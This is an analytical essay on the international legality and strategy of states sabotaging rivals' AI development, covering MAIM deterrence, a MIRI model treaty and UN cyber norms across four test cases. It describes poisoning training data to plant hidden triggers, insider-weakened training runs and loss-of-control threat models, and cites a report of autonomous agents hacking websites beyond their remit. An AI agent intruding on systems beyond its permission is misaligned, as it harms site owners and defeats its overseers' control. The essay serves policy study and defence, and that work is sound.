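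Kurosaki thinks data poisoning falls outside even the British version, because covertly manipulating training data does not take away a state's freedom to choose its policies. But secretly altering an election count also involves no demand, and the government may never find out, yet both Britain and the United States regard manipulating election results as a violation. Secrecy therefore cannot be the reason. If poisoning a model is different, it must be because a model is less central to the state than an election, and that is a question of which matters are reserved to the state rather than of coercion.

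The narrow reading also covers more than it first appears to, because it includes stopping a state from acting as well as forcing it to act. Braverman's examples include a cyber operation that delays an election. The reading would also cover an operation that stopped a government from completing an AI model for its own armed forces.

MAIM raises the opposite problem, because threatening rivals with sabotage so that they hold back comes close to making a demand. The sabotage most likely to deter is therefore also the most coercive. An operation that goes unnoticed is easier to defend in law but does not deter anyone.

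### Whether a company's research is a state's affair

To count as prohibited intervention, an operation must be coercive and also concern something the state is entitled to decide freely. It isn't obvious that a private company's training run qualifies.

In her speech, Braverman listed four sectors in which disruptive cyber operations are likely to be unlawful: energy, essential medical care, economic stability and democratic processes. AI research is not among them, although she called the list non-exhaustive. Several of her examples involve services that private companies often run, such as the supply of medicines or the systems behind lending and insurance. Krass argues explicitly that healthcare can be a reserved matter whether it is provided by the state or mostly by the private sector.

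Private ownership therefore does not settle the question. But in all these examples, the company provides a service that the population depends on and the government is expected to secure. A company training its next commercial model may not yet have such a role.

The official example closest to AI research is vaccine research during a pandemic. The American statement of 2021 mentions it when suggesting that coercive interference with a state's ability to protect its population's health could be a prohibited intervention. Research can therefore be protected before it has produced anything. But the example ties the research to an urgent public need, and a government would have to show something similar for AI. That would be easiest for a model intended for its armed forces, since Estonia includes military and security systems among reserved matters.

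Governments are starting to adopt policies that they can cite as evidence that whether and how to develop AI is a national choice. Kurosaki notes that Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan calls AI compute "critical strategic assets", and that an American executive order of June 2026 tells agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems as critical national infrastructure. He also cites a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries to build AI that foreigners do not control. A saboteur could reply that the state is still free to make its own choices about AI after one company's training run has failed, and this reply has some force when the country has several other developers.

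The boundary can also move in the other direction. Krass recalls that an earlier world court treated the reserved domain as relative, shrinking as states take on obligations to each other. If states agreed by treaty to limit certain kinds of training, a project that exceeded the limits would no longer be a purely domestic matter. Sabotaging it would be harder to call an intervention, although other rules would still apply.

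### The threshold for force, and the example of Stuxnet

The permissive view accepts that sabotage becomes unlawful if it amounts to force. Under Britain's 2021 statement, a cyber operation can be a use of force if its effects are the same as, or similar to, those of conventional weapons, and can be an armed attack if its "scale and effects" are equivalent to those of a conventional armed attack. Lawyers therefore look at how many people an operation killed or hurt and how much property it destroyed, and pay little attention to the code. Wright's example was a hack that interferes with a nuclear reactor and causes widespread loss of life.

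The American test is similar. Under the 2021 statement, it depends on whether an operation causes death, injury or significant destruction, and also on the context, the target and the intent of whoever was responsible. The statement discusses force and armed attack together, whereas Britain describes them separately and so leaves room for uses of force too minor to permit self-defence. According to Ney, Pentagon lawyers ask whether the physical damage would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it.

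Stuxnet is the obvious test case for this view. The worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant until some failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about a thousand machines. The United States and Israel are widely thought to be responsible, but neither has officially admitted it.

On the tests above, Stuxnet looks like a use of force, since a bomb that wrecked the same centrifuges would certainly have been one. Some of the experts behind the first Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, thought it even reached the level of an armed attack, unless it could be justified as anticipatory self-defence.

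Governments said much less. Iran's president acknowledged in November 2010 that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Corn and Jensen observe that many people argue that Stuxnet was a use of force, but that no state has asserted this. Iran may have held back for practical reasons, since such a claim would have raised expectations of a military response and drawn attention to the damage. Its silence is therefore poor evidence that it thought the operation lawful, but it does show that even physical destruction may produce no official legal complaint. A complaint is probably even less likely when the sabotage destroys nothing.

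Stuxnet supports Corn and Jensen's conclusion that data poisoning is unlikely to be force, because Stuxnet looks like force only in that it broke machinery. Case 2 involves a similar deception, in which managers see nothing wrong, but nothing breaks. The result is odd, because spoiling a training run might set a rival back further than burning out a few hundred chips, yet only the burned chips would look like the work of a weapon.

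Data poisoning could still cause physical harm later. If a rival planted a flaw that made a model shut down a power grid, and the model was eventually put in charge of one, people might die. The American test covers activities that "proximately result" in death or significant destruction, so whether the poisoning counted as force would depend on how directly the deaths followed from the planted data and whether the saboteur intended them. Corn and Jensen accept that some cyber sabotage can be force, and data poisoning might qualify in this way.

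### Whether Britain and the United States leave their own AI unprotected

Kurosaki's main objection to the permissive view is that it harms the states that hold it. He argues that the looseness allowing British and American agencies to enter foreign networks also leaves both countries without a clear legal complaint when someone enters theirs.

Kurosaki's best example involves a military trial that Britain hosted in April 2023 under AUKUS, its security partnership with Australia and the United States. The three countries connected their drones and retrained AI models in flight. If an adversary got into that shared system and poisoned the data, Kurosaki argues, Britain could not call the intrusion a breach of sovereignty. It could not take countermeasures either, because those require a prior wrong. It could only respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as sanctions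 and expelling diplomats, or plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril.

He does not think sanctions and indictments can replace a joint finding that the intrusion was illegal. Each ally can impose them under its own domestic law, but he regards a joint finding as the basis for any collective response beyond retorsion.

The reply is strongest where the intruder does real harm. Poisoning military models could well count as a prohibited intervention on Braverman's wider reading, because a state's control over its armed forces is central to its sovereignty. The United States has also never ruled out that an operation below the level of intervention may be illegal, so it could decide that a serious attack on its AI was one of the "certain circumstances" it mentioned in 2021.

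Kurosaki is right that Britain has no good legal complaint about theft or about intruders who only look around. A British official might answer that this is a reasonable tradeoff. Retorsion is always available, as Braverman stressed, and a legal rule would not keep out states that break into networks and deny it. Under such a rule, Britain would give up operations it values and gain a right to complain about intrusions it still could not stop.

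The value of that bargain depends on who has more to lose. Kurosaki argues that the American calculation would reverse if China's cyber capabilities caught up, because a state more exposed to attack gains more from a protective rule. He does not go as far as saying that Washington should adopt one. His narrower point, that Washington can no longer put off choosing between its legal position and its AI policy, is harder to rebut. A government that calls its AI a vital national asset but will not say which rule protects it may struggle to persuade others that an attack on that AI was unlawful.

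### The four test cases compared

The permissive view applies most easily to case 1, the corrupted web pages, because nothing is physically damaged and the rival makes no demand. If the rival aimed the flaw at a model that a government needed for an essential function, the operation might still be an intervention. Otherwise, a supporter of the view would call it lawful.

The conclusion in case 2 is much the same, because the weakened run harms a company but the state has not obviously lost control of anything it is entitled to decide. The six-week stoppage in case 3 is more disruptive, though still well short of force, and its legality depends mostly on the model's purpose. Stopping work on a commercial chatbot would probably be lawful, but stopping work on a system that the government needs for defence could be a prohibited intervention on the British reading.

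Case 4 is a violation even under the permissive view. The operation destroys chips and cuts power to a town, and Braverman lists preventing the supply of power to housing among her examples of unlawful intervention. A saboteur might claim that only the data centre was the target and the blackout was an accident. That could help against a charge of intervention, since Corn and Jensen treat the intended outcome as decisive, but a charge of using force would still rest on the physical destruction.

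The table assumes that the victim can prove who was responsible and that their conduct counts as the rival state's own.

| Test case | Access-based view | Effects-based view | Permissive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Corrupted data on public websites | Probably no breach, because the rival never enters the developer's systems | Possible breach if the victim can show that the flaw impaired the model | Probably lawful, unless it coercively disrupts an essential state function |
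| 2. Recruited employee weakens a run | Breach, if using the employee's pass counts as unauthorised entry by the state | Doubtful, because the run finished and lost function is hard to prove | Probably lawful for a commercial model; less clear for a military one |
| 3. Intruder stops training for six weeks | Breach on entry | Depends on whether lost data and time are serious enough | Not force; possibly an intervention if the state needs the model for an essential function |
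| 4. Chips destroyed and power cut to a town | Breach on entry | Breach, because of the physical damage | Unlawful: probably a use of force, and an intervention if the blackout was intended |

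## The view that sabotage of dangerous AI projects is justified

Supporters of MAIM make a stronger claim than Corn and Jensen do. They think some AI projects would endanger every other state, and that the threatened states would be justified in stopping them. They argue mostly from strategy and survival rather than law.

### Why a rival's superintelligence could be a threat

Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state built it alone, other states would be in danger whether or not that state kept control of it. With control, the state could develop weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might come to dominate its rivals completely. Without control, the AI could destroy both its makers and their rivals. A promise of peaceful use would do little to reassure other states.

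Proponents of MAIM worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months may not matter much at the ordinary pace of research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of MAIM, argue that a recursion could make such a lead overwhelming before anybody caught up. Human oversight would also be weakest during a recursion, so even the racing state's allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

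The next step in the argument is that rivals could sabotage such a project. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, security at most AI labs is lax and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but would rather spend the time and effort on staying ahead. Since rivals have both a motive and the means, Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state bidding for dominance should expect them to sabotage its AI projects. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their TIME article for general readers, predicts that this will become the default.

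In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes the prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects from the recommendation that they should. Either could be right without the other, since states might carry out sabotage that is a terrible idea or be too cautious to try sabotage that is a good one. To justify sabotage, MAIM's supporters have to defend the recommendation by showing that a world of mutual threats is safer than the alternatives.

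James Fearon, a political scientist, disputes the premise about domination in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It would have to disable nearly all the rival's weapons at once, without being able to rehearse realistically, against an opponent that could use decoys, keep its systems off any network and find other ways to deliver a warhead. If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would be damaging but survivable, and the case for sabotage would be much weaker.

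Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, adds in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, true or not. A mistaken fear of domination could therefore lead to an attack as easily as a well-founded one. This makes MAIM's prediction of sabotage more plausible, but it weakens the case for recommending MAIM, because some of the sabotage would target dangers that did not exist.

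### The ladder, and how to keep it steady

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. The first step is espionage, to find out what the rival is doing. The second is covert sabotage, in which recruited insiders or hidden intruders spoil a training run. The third is overt cyberattacks on a data centre or its power and cooling, and the fourth is physical attacks on the data centre. The last is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states with good cyber capabilities will not need to attack physically. Escalating in steps also gives the rival several chances to back down.

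Cases 1 and 2, the planted web pages and the recruited employee, belong on the covert rung. Case 4, the attack on cooling or power, is an overt cyberattack and so ranks below a missile strike, though lawyers who judge attacks by their effects might treat the two alike. A state could therefore think it was on a moderate rung while its opponent's lawyers were discussing whether the attack was a use of force.

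Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep the standoff stable. Rivals should explain their escalation ladders to each other, so neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Data centres should be built in remote places, which would spare a town like the one in case 4. Joint off-switches would let rivals halt a project without attacking it.

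MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction but works quite differently. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer but more worrying, because the most likely targets of AI sabotage have nuclear weapons to retaliate with and Iran did not.

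MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney points out that a supporter of MAIM might even advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, since it would leave rivals with less to see and fewer options short of missiles. This would be difficult to put into practice, because the US government would in effect be asking its companies to stay vulnerable to Chinese intelligence, and thieves and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses.

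Other RAND researchers recommend the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours dispersing, concealing and defending AI facilities, so that nobody expects a first strike to succeed. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, which gave neither a reason to strike first.

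### Whether a bid for dominance is an act of war

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published soon after the MAIM proposal, objects that threats to sabotage another state's AI are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, so its bid "can be considered an act of war", while a rival that threatens sabotage is only trying to preserve a balance of power.

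The reply depends on what the racing state intends, which outsiders may not know. Hendrycks and Khoja write in one place of pursuing dominance and in another only of building superintelligence, and a state or company could do the second without intending the first. They can answer that a loss of control would threaten everyone whatever the builder intended. But then their justification for sabotage is the project's danger, and calling the project an act of war adds nothing to that argument. Nor does it settle whether sabotage would legally count as self-defence.

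The argument also covers fewer projects than it may seem to. Nothing in the four test cases suggests a recursion or a bid for dominance, so MAIM would not justify any of the operations without some further fact about the model's purpose or how dangerous it was.

Hendrycks and Khoja admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change because "geopolitical norms adapt to strategic realities", and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that once security officials understand the stakes, states will find it easy enough to justify disrupting a rival's project, to their own citizens and other governments alike.

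Norms would have to change considerably for MAIM to hold. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments treat AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. States would have to come to see at least some training as the hostile act. Cyber sabotage would need a smaller change because states are already used to cyberattacks, as Delaney observes in his later review. Mazarr sees little sign of either change so far. By his account, American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a long competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

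The nuclear precedent shows that ideas about security can change completely within a few decades, but it is only weak evidence that states would come to accept sabotage of dangerous AI projects. The superpowers came to tolerate each other's arsenals without accepting that either was entitled to sabotage the other's.

### A treaty that would authorise sabotage

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want states to ban superintelligence. A model treaty accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and its Article XII would let members enforce the ban themselves. If a member had credible evidence that a state or anyone else was developing superintelligence, or was about to, it could sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize the project's chips or destroy them by military action.

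The article allows this action only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government, and it must stop once the danger has passed. It must also publish a statement giving the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will end. The treaty's Executive Council then reviews the action. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action that follows the rules.

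These limits go well beyond anything in MAIM, though some are weaker than they look. The state that wants to act decides whether the evidence is credible, and the review comes afterwards. Article XII also justifies early action on the grounds that superintelligence could quickly become a threat, so a government could describe almost any case as an emergency and skip the sanctions. Members must limit harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", so the protection depends heavily on how the mission is defined.

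The treaty still differs from MAIM in a way that matters for fairness. Under MAIM, a state threatens its rival to protect itself and may keep developing advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to stay competitive while it deters others. Under the treaty, a state that carries out sabotage has also given up superintelligence, so it can't claim to be enforcing the rule while racing ahead. Members have also agreed in advance that their own projects might be attacked.

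Article XII also covers states that have not joined the treaty or agreed to its terms. Treaty members would be acting much as MAIM recommends against these states, using force or sabotage based on their own judgement of the danger. The article relies on the right of self-defence, but it is disputable whether that right extends to stopping research.

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence and agreement as compatible. They argue that wary states would never accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to set up the necessary inspections. On this account, MAIM could be a first stage of something like the treaty.

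### Whether the threats would work

Rehman and colleagues worry that MAIM would make war more likely. In a passage quoted by Mazarr, their commentary argues that neither side could tell when the other's AI had become dangerous, so each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. They expect "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger. They argue that states fearing a sudden breakthrough would be tempted to strike early even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least give them other steps to take first.

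That answer is partly convincing, because a race to superintelligence could frighten governments into attacking even without a doctrine that encourages it. But a doctrine can still make matters worse. Under MAIM, governments would prepare the means to attack and tell their rivals they were ready to use them, which is unlikely to calm an opponent that already expects the worst.

Sabotage might also provoke a response too dangerous for the saboteur to risk. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. If Washington expected this, it would not take their threat of sabotage very seriously.

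It is also unclear whether sabotage can stop a determined state. Wildeford and Delaney observe that a state can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere, or spread it across many sites. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that developers can restore a saved copy of a model, and that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI concludes that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than prevent it, and a delay may not deter a government that thinks the prize is world dominance.

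Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue that a state that disrupts a project in advance does not need a guaranteed second strike and, more controversially, that it need not be identifiable. This answers several of Wildeford and Delaney's comparisons, but not the doubt that sabotage would succeed. The better reply to that doubt is that a delay is still useful. A rival that has to protect itself has fewer resources for research, and one that continues despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions.

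Rehman and colleagues also raised a problem about incentives, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. This reasoning holds only if the threat covers all advanced AI. If rivals threaten to sabotage only a recursion, a state that holds back can keep the rest of its AI industry, so it has something to lose by racing. The narrower threat works only if rivals can recognise a recursion.

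Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will describe what actually happens at about 25 per cent. This is the product of three estimates: about 70 per cent that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, about 60 per cent that China would then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 per cent that the United States would then back down. The figures are personal judgements and, as he recognises, hard to separate, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. But they help to show how much MAIM requires. The six-week stoppage in case 3 would be a serious operation, but far shorter than the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate.

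He does not think the estimate settles whether states should want MAIM. Someone who believes superintelligence will be uncontrollable without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks the technical problem is manageable and nuclear war is the greater danger would not.

### Where the line is, and who can see it

A threat works best when the rival knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues' clearest red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI research is fully automated. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. It also doubts that this point would be easy to see, because AI makes researchers more productive gradually. A government could approach full automation in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

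Moving the line earlier would also make it harder to tell which projects had crossed it. A company that sets out to build a better programming model may also produce a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and they often find ways to extend its abilities after training. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge all this from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on such observation and that the proposal underestimates the difficulty.

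Inspections would help, but MIRI thinks MAIM's way of getting them is circular. Under MAIM, a state uses the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Yet it cannot threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can tell when the line has been crossed, and for that it needs the inspections. MIRI thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which looks much more like blackmail.

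Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russian pilots near NATO territory would probably act more boldly if they were sure that nobody would shoot.

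These examples show that deterrence can survive some vagueness about the threshold, and uncertainty about how a rival will respond can make a state cautious. In both examples, however, the forbidden act is easy to notice. A government knows when its power grid has failed or a foreign jet has crossed its border, but it might not know that software in a distant data centre has taken over the last of the researchers' work. That uncertainty about whether anything has happened tends to help the state hiding the work.

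MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Outsiders can monitor factories and large buildings far more easily than a model's abilities. But this would prevent or delay many useful applications, and the policy would resemble the ban in the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty more than the selective threats of MAIM.

### A public threat carried out in secret

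Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack. They also recommend covert methods, partly because these may leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. A state may not be able to make its readiness common knowledge while keeping its attacks covert.

Sabotage can deter rivals up to a point even if each operation stays secret. A government could announce that it would sabotage any attempt at recursive AI self-improvement without revealing individual operations, much as a shop can deter thieves by advertising that it employs plain-clothes detectives without identifying them. A rival that believed the announcement might hold back, even if it never learned which of its failures were accidents.

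Hendrycks and Khoja expect the first acts of sabotage to work as "a message that a line has been crossed". But the managers in case 2 receive no message, because they blame their research plan. They will probably change the plan and try again. If the rival then escalates to something visible, the managers will see its second or third step as the first attack.

A government that has heard its rival threaten sabotage may also mistake an ordinary training failure for an attack. Training runs disappoint for many innocent reasons, and this mistake becomes easier to make as the threat becomes better known. The government could then retaliate even though no attack took place.

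A saboteur could avoid both problems by privately admitting what it had done, but the developer would then know to look for the damage and could return to an earlier copy of the model. Much of the value of covert sabotage comes from the victim not knowing about it, so an operation that sends a clear warning will usually cause less delay.

States also have less reason to fear using covert sabotage than any other step on the escalation ladder. Mueller argues in the Kreps and colleagues collection that threats of punishment are much less effective against attacks that the victim cannot attribute. The likely result is frequent covert sabotage that deters very little. MIRI reports this pattern from tabletop exercises, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both continued their programmes more slowly. The exercises were few and the players faced no real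 risks, but they are the closest MAIM has come to being tested.

Article XII addresses the problem by requiring the acting state to make a public statement, although it may wait until "security permits". The state would eventually have to admit recruiting the employee. MAIM has no such requirement. This weakens the prediction that norms will adapt, because other governments have no state practice to accept if the saboteur stays hidden.

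## The view that states should agree not to sabotage each other's AI

Rivals could also agree not to sabotage each other's AI. Each would give up a way of slowing the other down and gain some assurance that its own training runs would not be sabotaged. No government appears to have formally proposed a norm specifically against sabotaging AI development. The nearest existing commitments are the UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace and a US-Chinese agreement of September 2026 to talk about AI incidents.

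### Why rivals might both prefer a promise

The main argument for an agreement is reciprocity, since American and Chinese developers are vulnerable to the same kinds of sabotage. If both governments practise it, both get slower and less reliable AI and pay more for security, which is roughly what happened in MIRI's tabletop exercises. The balance between them may end up much the same if both hold back, without the damage or the risk of retaliation.

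Sabotage may also make AI more dangerous. A saboteur who plants a hidden flaw in a rival's model cannot control where the rival later uses the model, so a flaw meant to waste a developer's money could end up in a hospital or a weapons system. Even a government that fears its rival's AI has some reason not to make it less predictable.

Another reason for an agreement is that software can now cause an incident that nobody ordered. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites OpenAI's admission that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. It quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who doubts that Washington or Beijing could convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not deliberate. A government that had promised not to sabotage its rival's AI would have a reason to explain an accident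 quickly, though the promise would not prove its innocence.

The two sides would not gain equally, though, because the country that is behind has less to protect and more to gain from disruption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. If the Chinese government believed it was behind, it might want something in return for giving up sabotage. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026), citing *Nikkei Asia*, reported before the September summit that Beijing hoped to reopen the export controls on high-end chips, while Washington's priority was to curb AI-directed cyberattacks.

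Supporters of MAIM would object that a promise not to sabotage rivals' AI might protect a reckless project. States could make an exception for dangerous AI, but each would then judge for itself which projects were dangerous, and a government that wanted to sabotage a rival could usually find grounds. A promise without the exception is clearer, but a government that seriously feared losing control of its future would probably break it. The promise is therefore easiest to defend for ordinary AI development, but outsiders find it hard to tell which projects are ordinary.

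### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. A later group, with experts from 25 countries including China, Russia, the United States and Britain, explained each norm in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021).

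The norm that comes closest to AI sabotage concerns critical infrastructure. It asks each state not to carry out or knowingly back "ICT activity contrary to its obligations under international law" if the activity deliberately damages such infrastructure, or otherwise impairs its use and operation "to provide services to the public". (ICT, for information and communications technologies, is the UN's usual term for computers and networks.)

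The condition about existing obligations limits the norm most. The norm covers an operation only if another rule already makes it unlawful, so it cannot settle the dispute between the access-based, effects-based and permissive views. For the African Union, unauthorised entry is enough to meet this condition. If Corn and Jensen are right that careful data poisoning breaks no rule, it does not violate the norm either. The experts accepted this consequence, writing that the norms are not meant to rule out conduct that is "otherwise consistent with international law".

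The norm still has some practical use. The experts encouraged governments to apply "comprehensive review and oversight" to any operation that might affect another country's critical infrastructure. Officials who had to record why sabotaging a training run was acceptable might hesitate, even if their lawyers found no rule against it.

Each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. The experts' examples include energy, water, finance, telecommunications and elections, but not AI. The experts added that states may designate other sectors, and that they did not condone attacks on anything they had left out. A government can therefore bring a training cluster within the norm by declaring it critical. Britain did so for data centres in general in September 2024, and the American executive order of June 2026 treats AI systems in a similar way. Such a declaration is easy to make,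 and a rival that had no say in it may not take it seriously, particularly if it covers an entire industry.

The phrase about services to the public is harder to apply. Unlike a power station, a cluster that is training next year's model may not yet serve anyone outside the company. On one reading, the phrase applies only to operations that impair infrastructure without damaging it. The norm would then cover destroying chips at a designated cluster whether or not the cluster served the public, but it would cover stopping the cluster's work for six weeks only if some public service stopped too. On a stricter reading, "otherwise" implies that damage counts only if it also interrupts services, so the norm would not cover an attack on a site used only for training.

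Many data centres both train new models and run existing ones for customers. If an intruder stops a training run and also disrupts a widely used chatbot, the victim's case is easier to make because it can point to an interrupted service, though a careful saboteur would try to leave the chatbot running.

### The norm on supply chains

Another of the 2015 norms, on supply chains, has neither of those conditions. Under it, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain and should seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". The experts included backdoors among these functions, meaning secret ways into a system or secret behaviour built into it. A model that behaves normally until it receives a trigger phrase fits that description quite well.

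However, the experts had computer products and their vendors in mind. Most of the steps they suggested are for governments to take at home, such as certifying products, requiring vendors to build in security and prohibiting the introduction of hidden functions. The norm's wording does not settle whether a state that must stop its own companies from planting backdoors may plant them itself in another country's models. Allowing this would be strange, and a government acting in good faith would probably not read the norm that way. It is also unclear whether training data scraped from the web is part of an ICT supply chain, or whether an unfinished model is a product with "end users".

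This protection is uneven across the four test cases. Case 4 clearly falls under the infrastructure norm, because the blackout interrupts a public service and the attack is already unlawful on every legal view. The six-week stoppage in case 3 falls under it only if the victim has designated the cluster, some other rule makes the intrusion unlawful and, probably, the public loses a service. The infrastructure norm is of little help in case 2, because the employee weakens a model without interrupting anything. The supply-chain norm might apply if the employee planted a hidden function, but a merely mediocre run contains none. The supply-chain norm is the better argument against the poisoned web pages in case 1, though a rival could answer that a public web page is not a product.

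A victim government can also use the norms to ask for help. Under them, states should respond to appropriate requests when malicious activity from their territory is aimed at another country's critical infrastructure. The experts also wanted a notified state at least to acknowledge the notification. If the intruder in case 3 had worked through rented servers in a third country, that country's government might agree to shut them down without accepting any responsibility for the attack.

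### What the UN has added since

A UN working group open to all members worked on the same subjects from 2021 to 2025. States adopted its conclusions by consensus on 11 July 2025, in the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025). In its section on threats, states expressed concern that data centres and cloud services were increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity. They also stressed that AI systems and "the data used to train AI models" must be safe and secure.

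Neither point became a norm. States repeated the eleven existing norms and noted several proposals for new ones that they were still discussing. An opinion article in The National concludes that the report added nothing new, and notes that, after some governments objected, negotiators removed a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force. That is a fair judgement about rules, but the sentence on training data is still useful because states from every region accepted by consensus that such data needs protecting. They did not specify from whom, however, and a government could reasonably read the sentence as advice to developers about their own security.

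The UN's Global Mechanism, the permanent body that replaced the working group, has made little progress on norms in its first year. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports that members met in March 2026 and elected Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair after Russia complained about the procedure. They could not agree on an agenda for July. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, Iran and Russia wanted one agenda item to follow a paragraph of the 2025 outcome more exactly, the European Union and Canada regarded this as renegotiation, and the United States reserved its position.

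The UN Global Mechanism held its first substantive plenary from 20 to 24 July. NAMIB, a Russian information security association, reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that governments discussed threats, norms, law and ways to build confidence, and that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists meetings of the smaller thematic groups for 7 to 11 December. An AI norm could come up there, but the Mechanism has inherited a tradition of working by consensus, so a few determined governments could block it. After the March session, Global Partners Digital (2026) also asked whether consensus would produce progress or paralysis.

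### Proposals that come close

A norm written for the purpose could avoid the difficulties of the 2015 text. One proposal in the Cyber Policy Portal's database would have UN members agree on a common definition of critical infrastructure, with the aim of prohibiting any act that knowingly uses offensive cyber capabilities to damage or impair it. The prohibition would apply even if the act broke no other rule, and the common definition would stop each state from deciding alone what the rule protects. The proposal does not single out AI, and governments would have to agree on whether the definition covered AI training.

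China has addressed AI more directly. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed disrupting the global AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", wording aimed mainly at American export controls. A cyberattack on a chip factory or data centre would disrupt the supply chain at least as much, so China could hardly object to export controls on these grounds while defending such an attack. But the statement does not commit China to leaving other countries' training runs alone.

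Kurosaki quotes a more general Chinese statement that fits sabotage better. In 2015, Xi Jinping insisted that states should neither carry out nor tolerate cyber activities that "undermine other countries' national security". Taken literally, this would rule out sabotaging any AI project that mattered to another country's security, as well as much of the hacking that Western governments attribute to China. Other governments are therefore unlikely to rely on it by itself.

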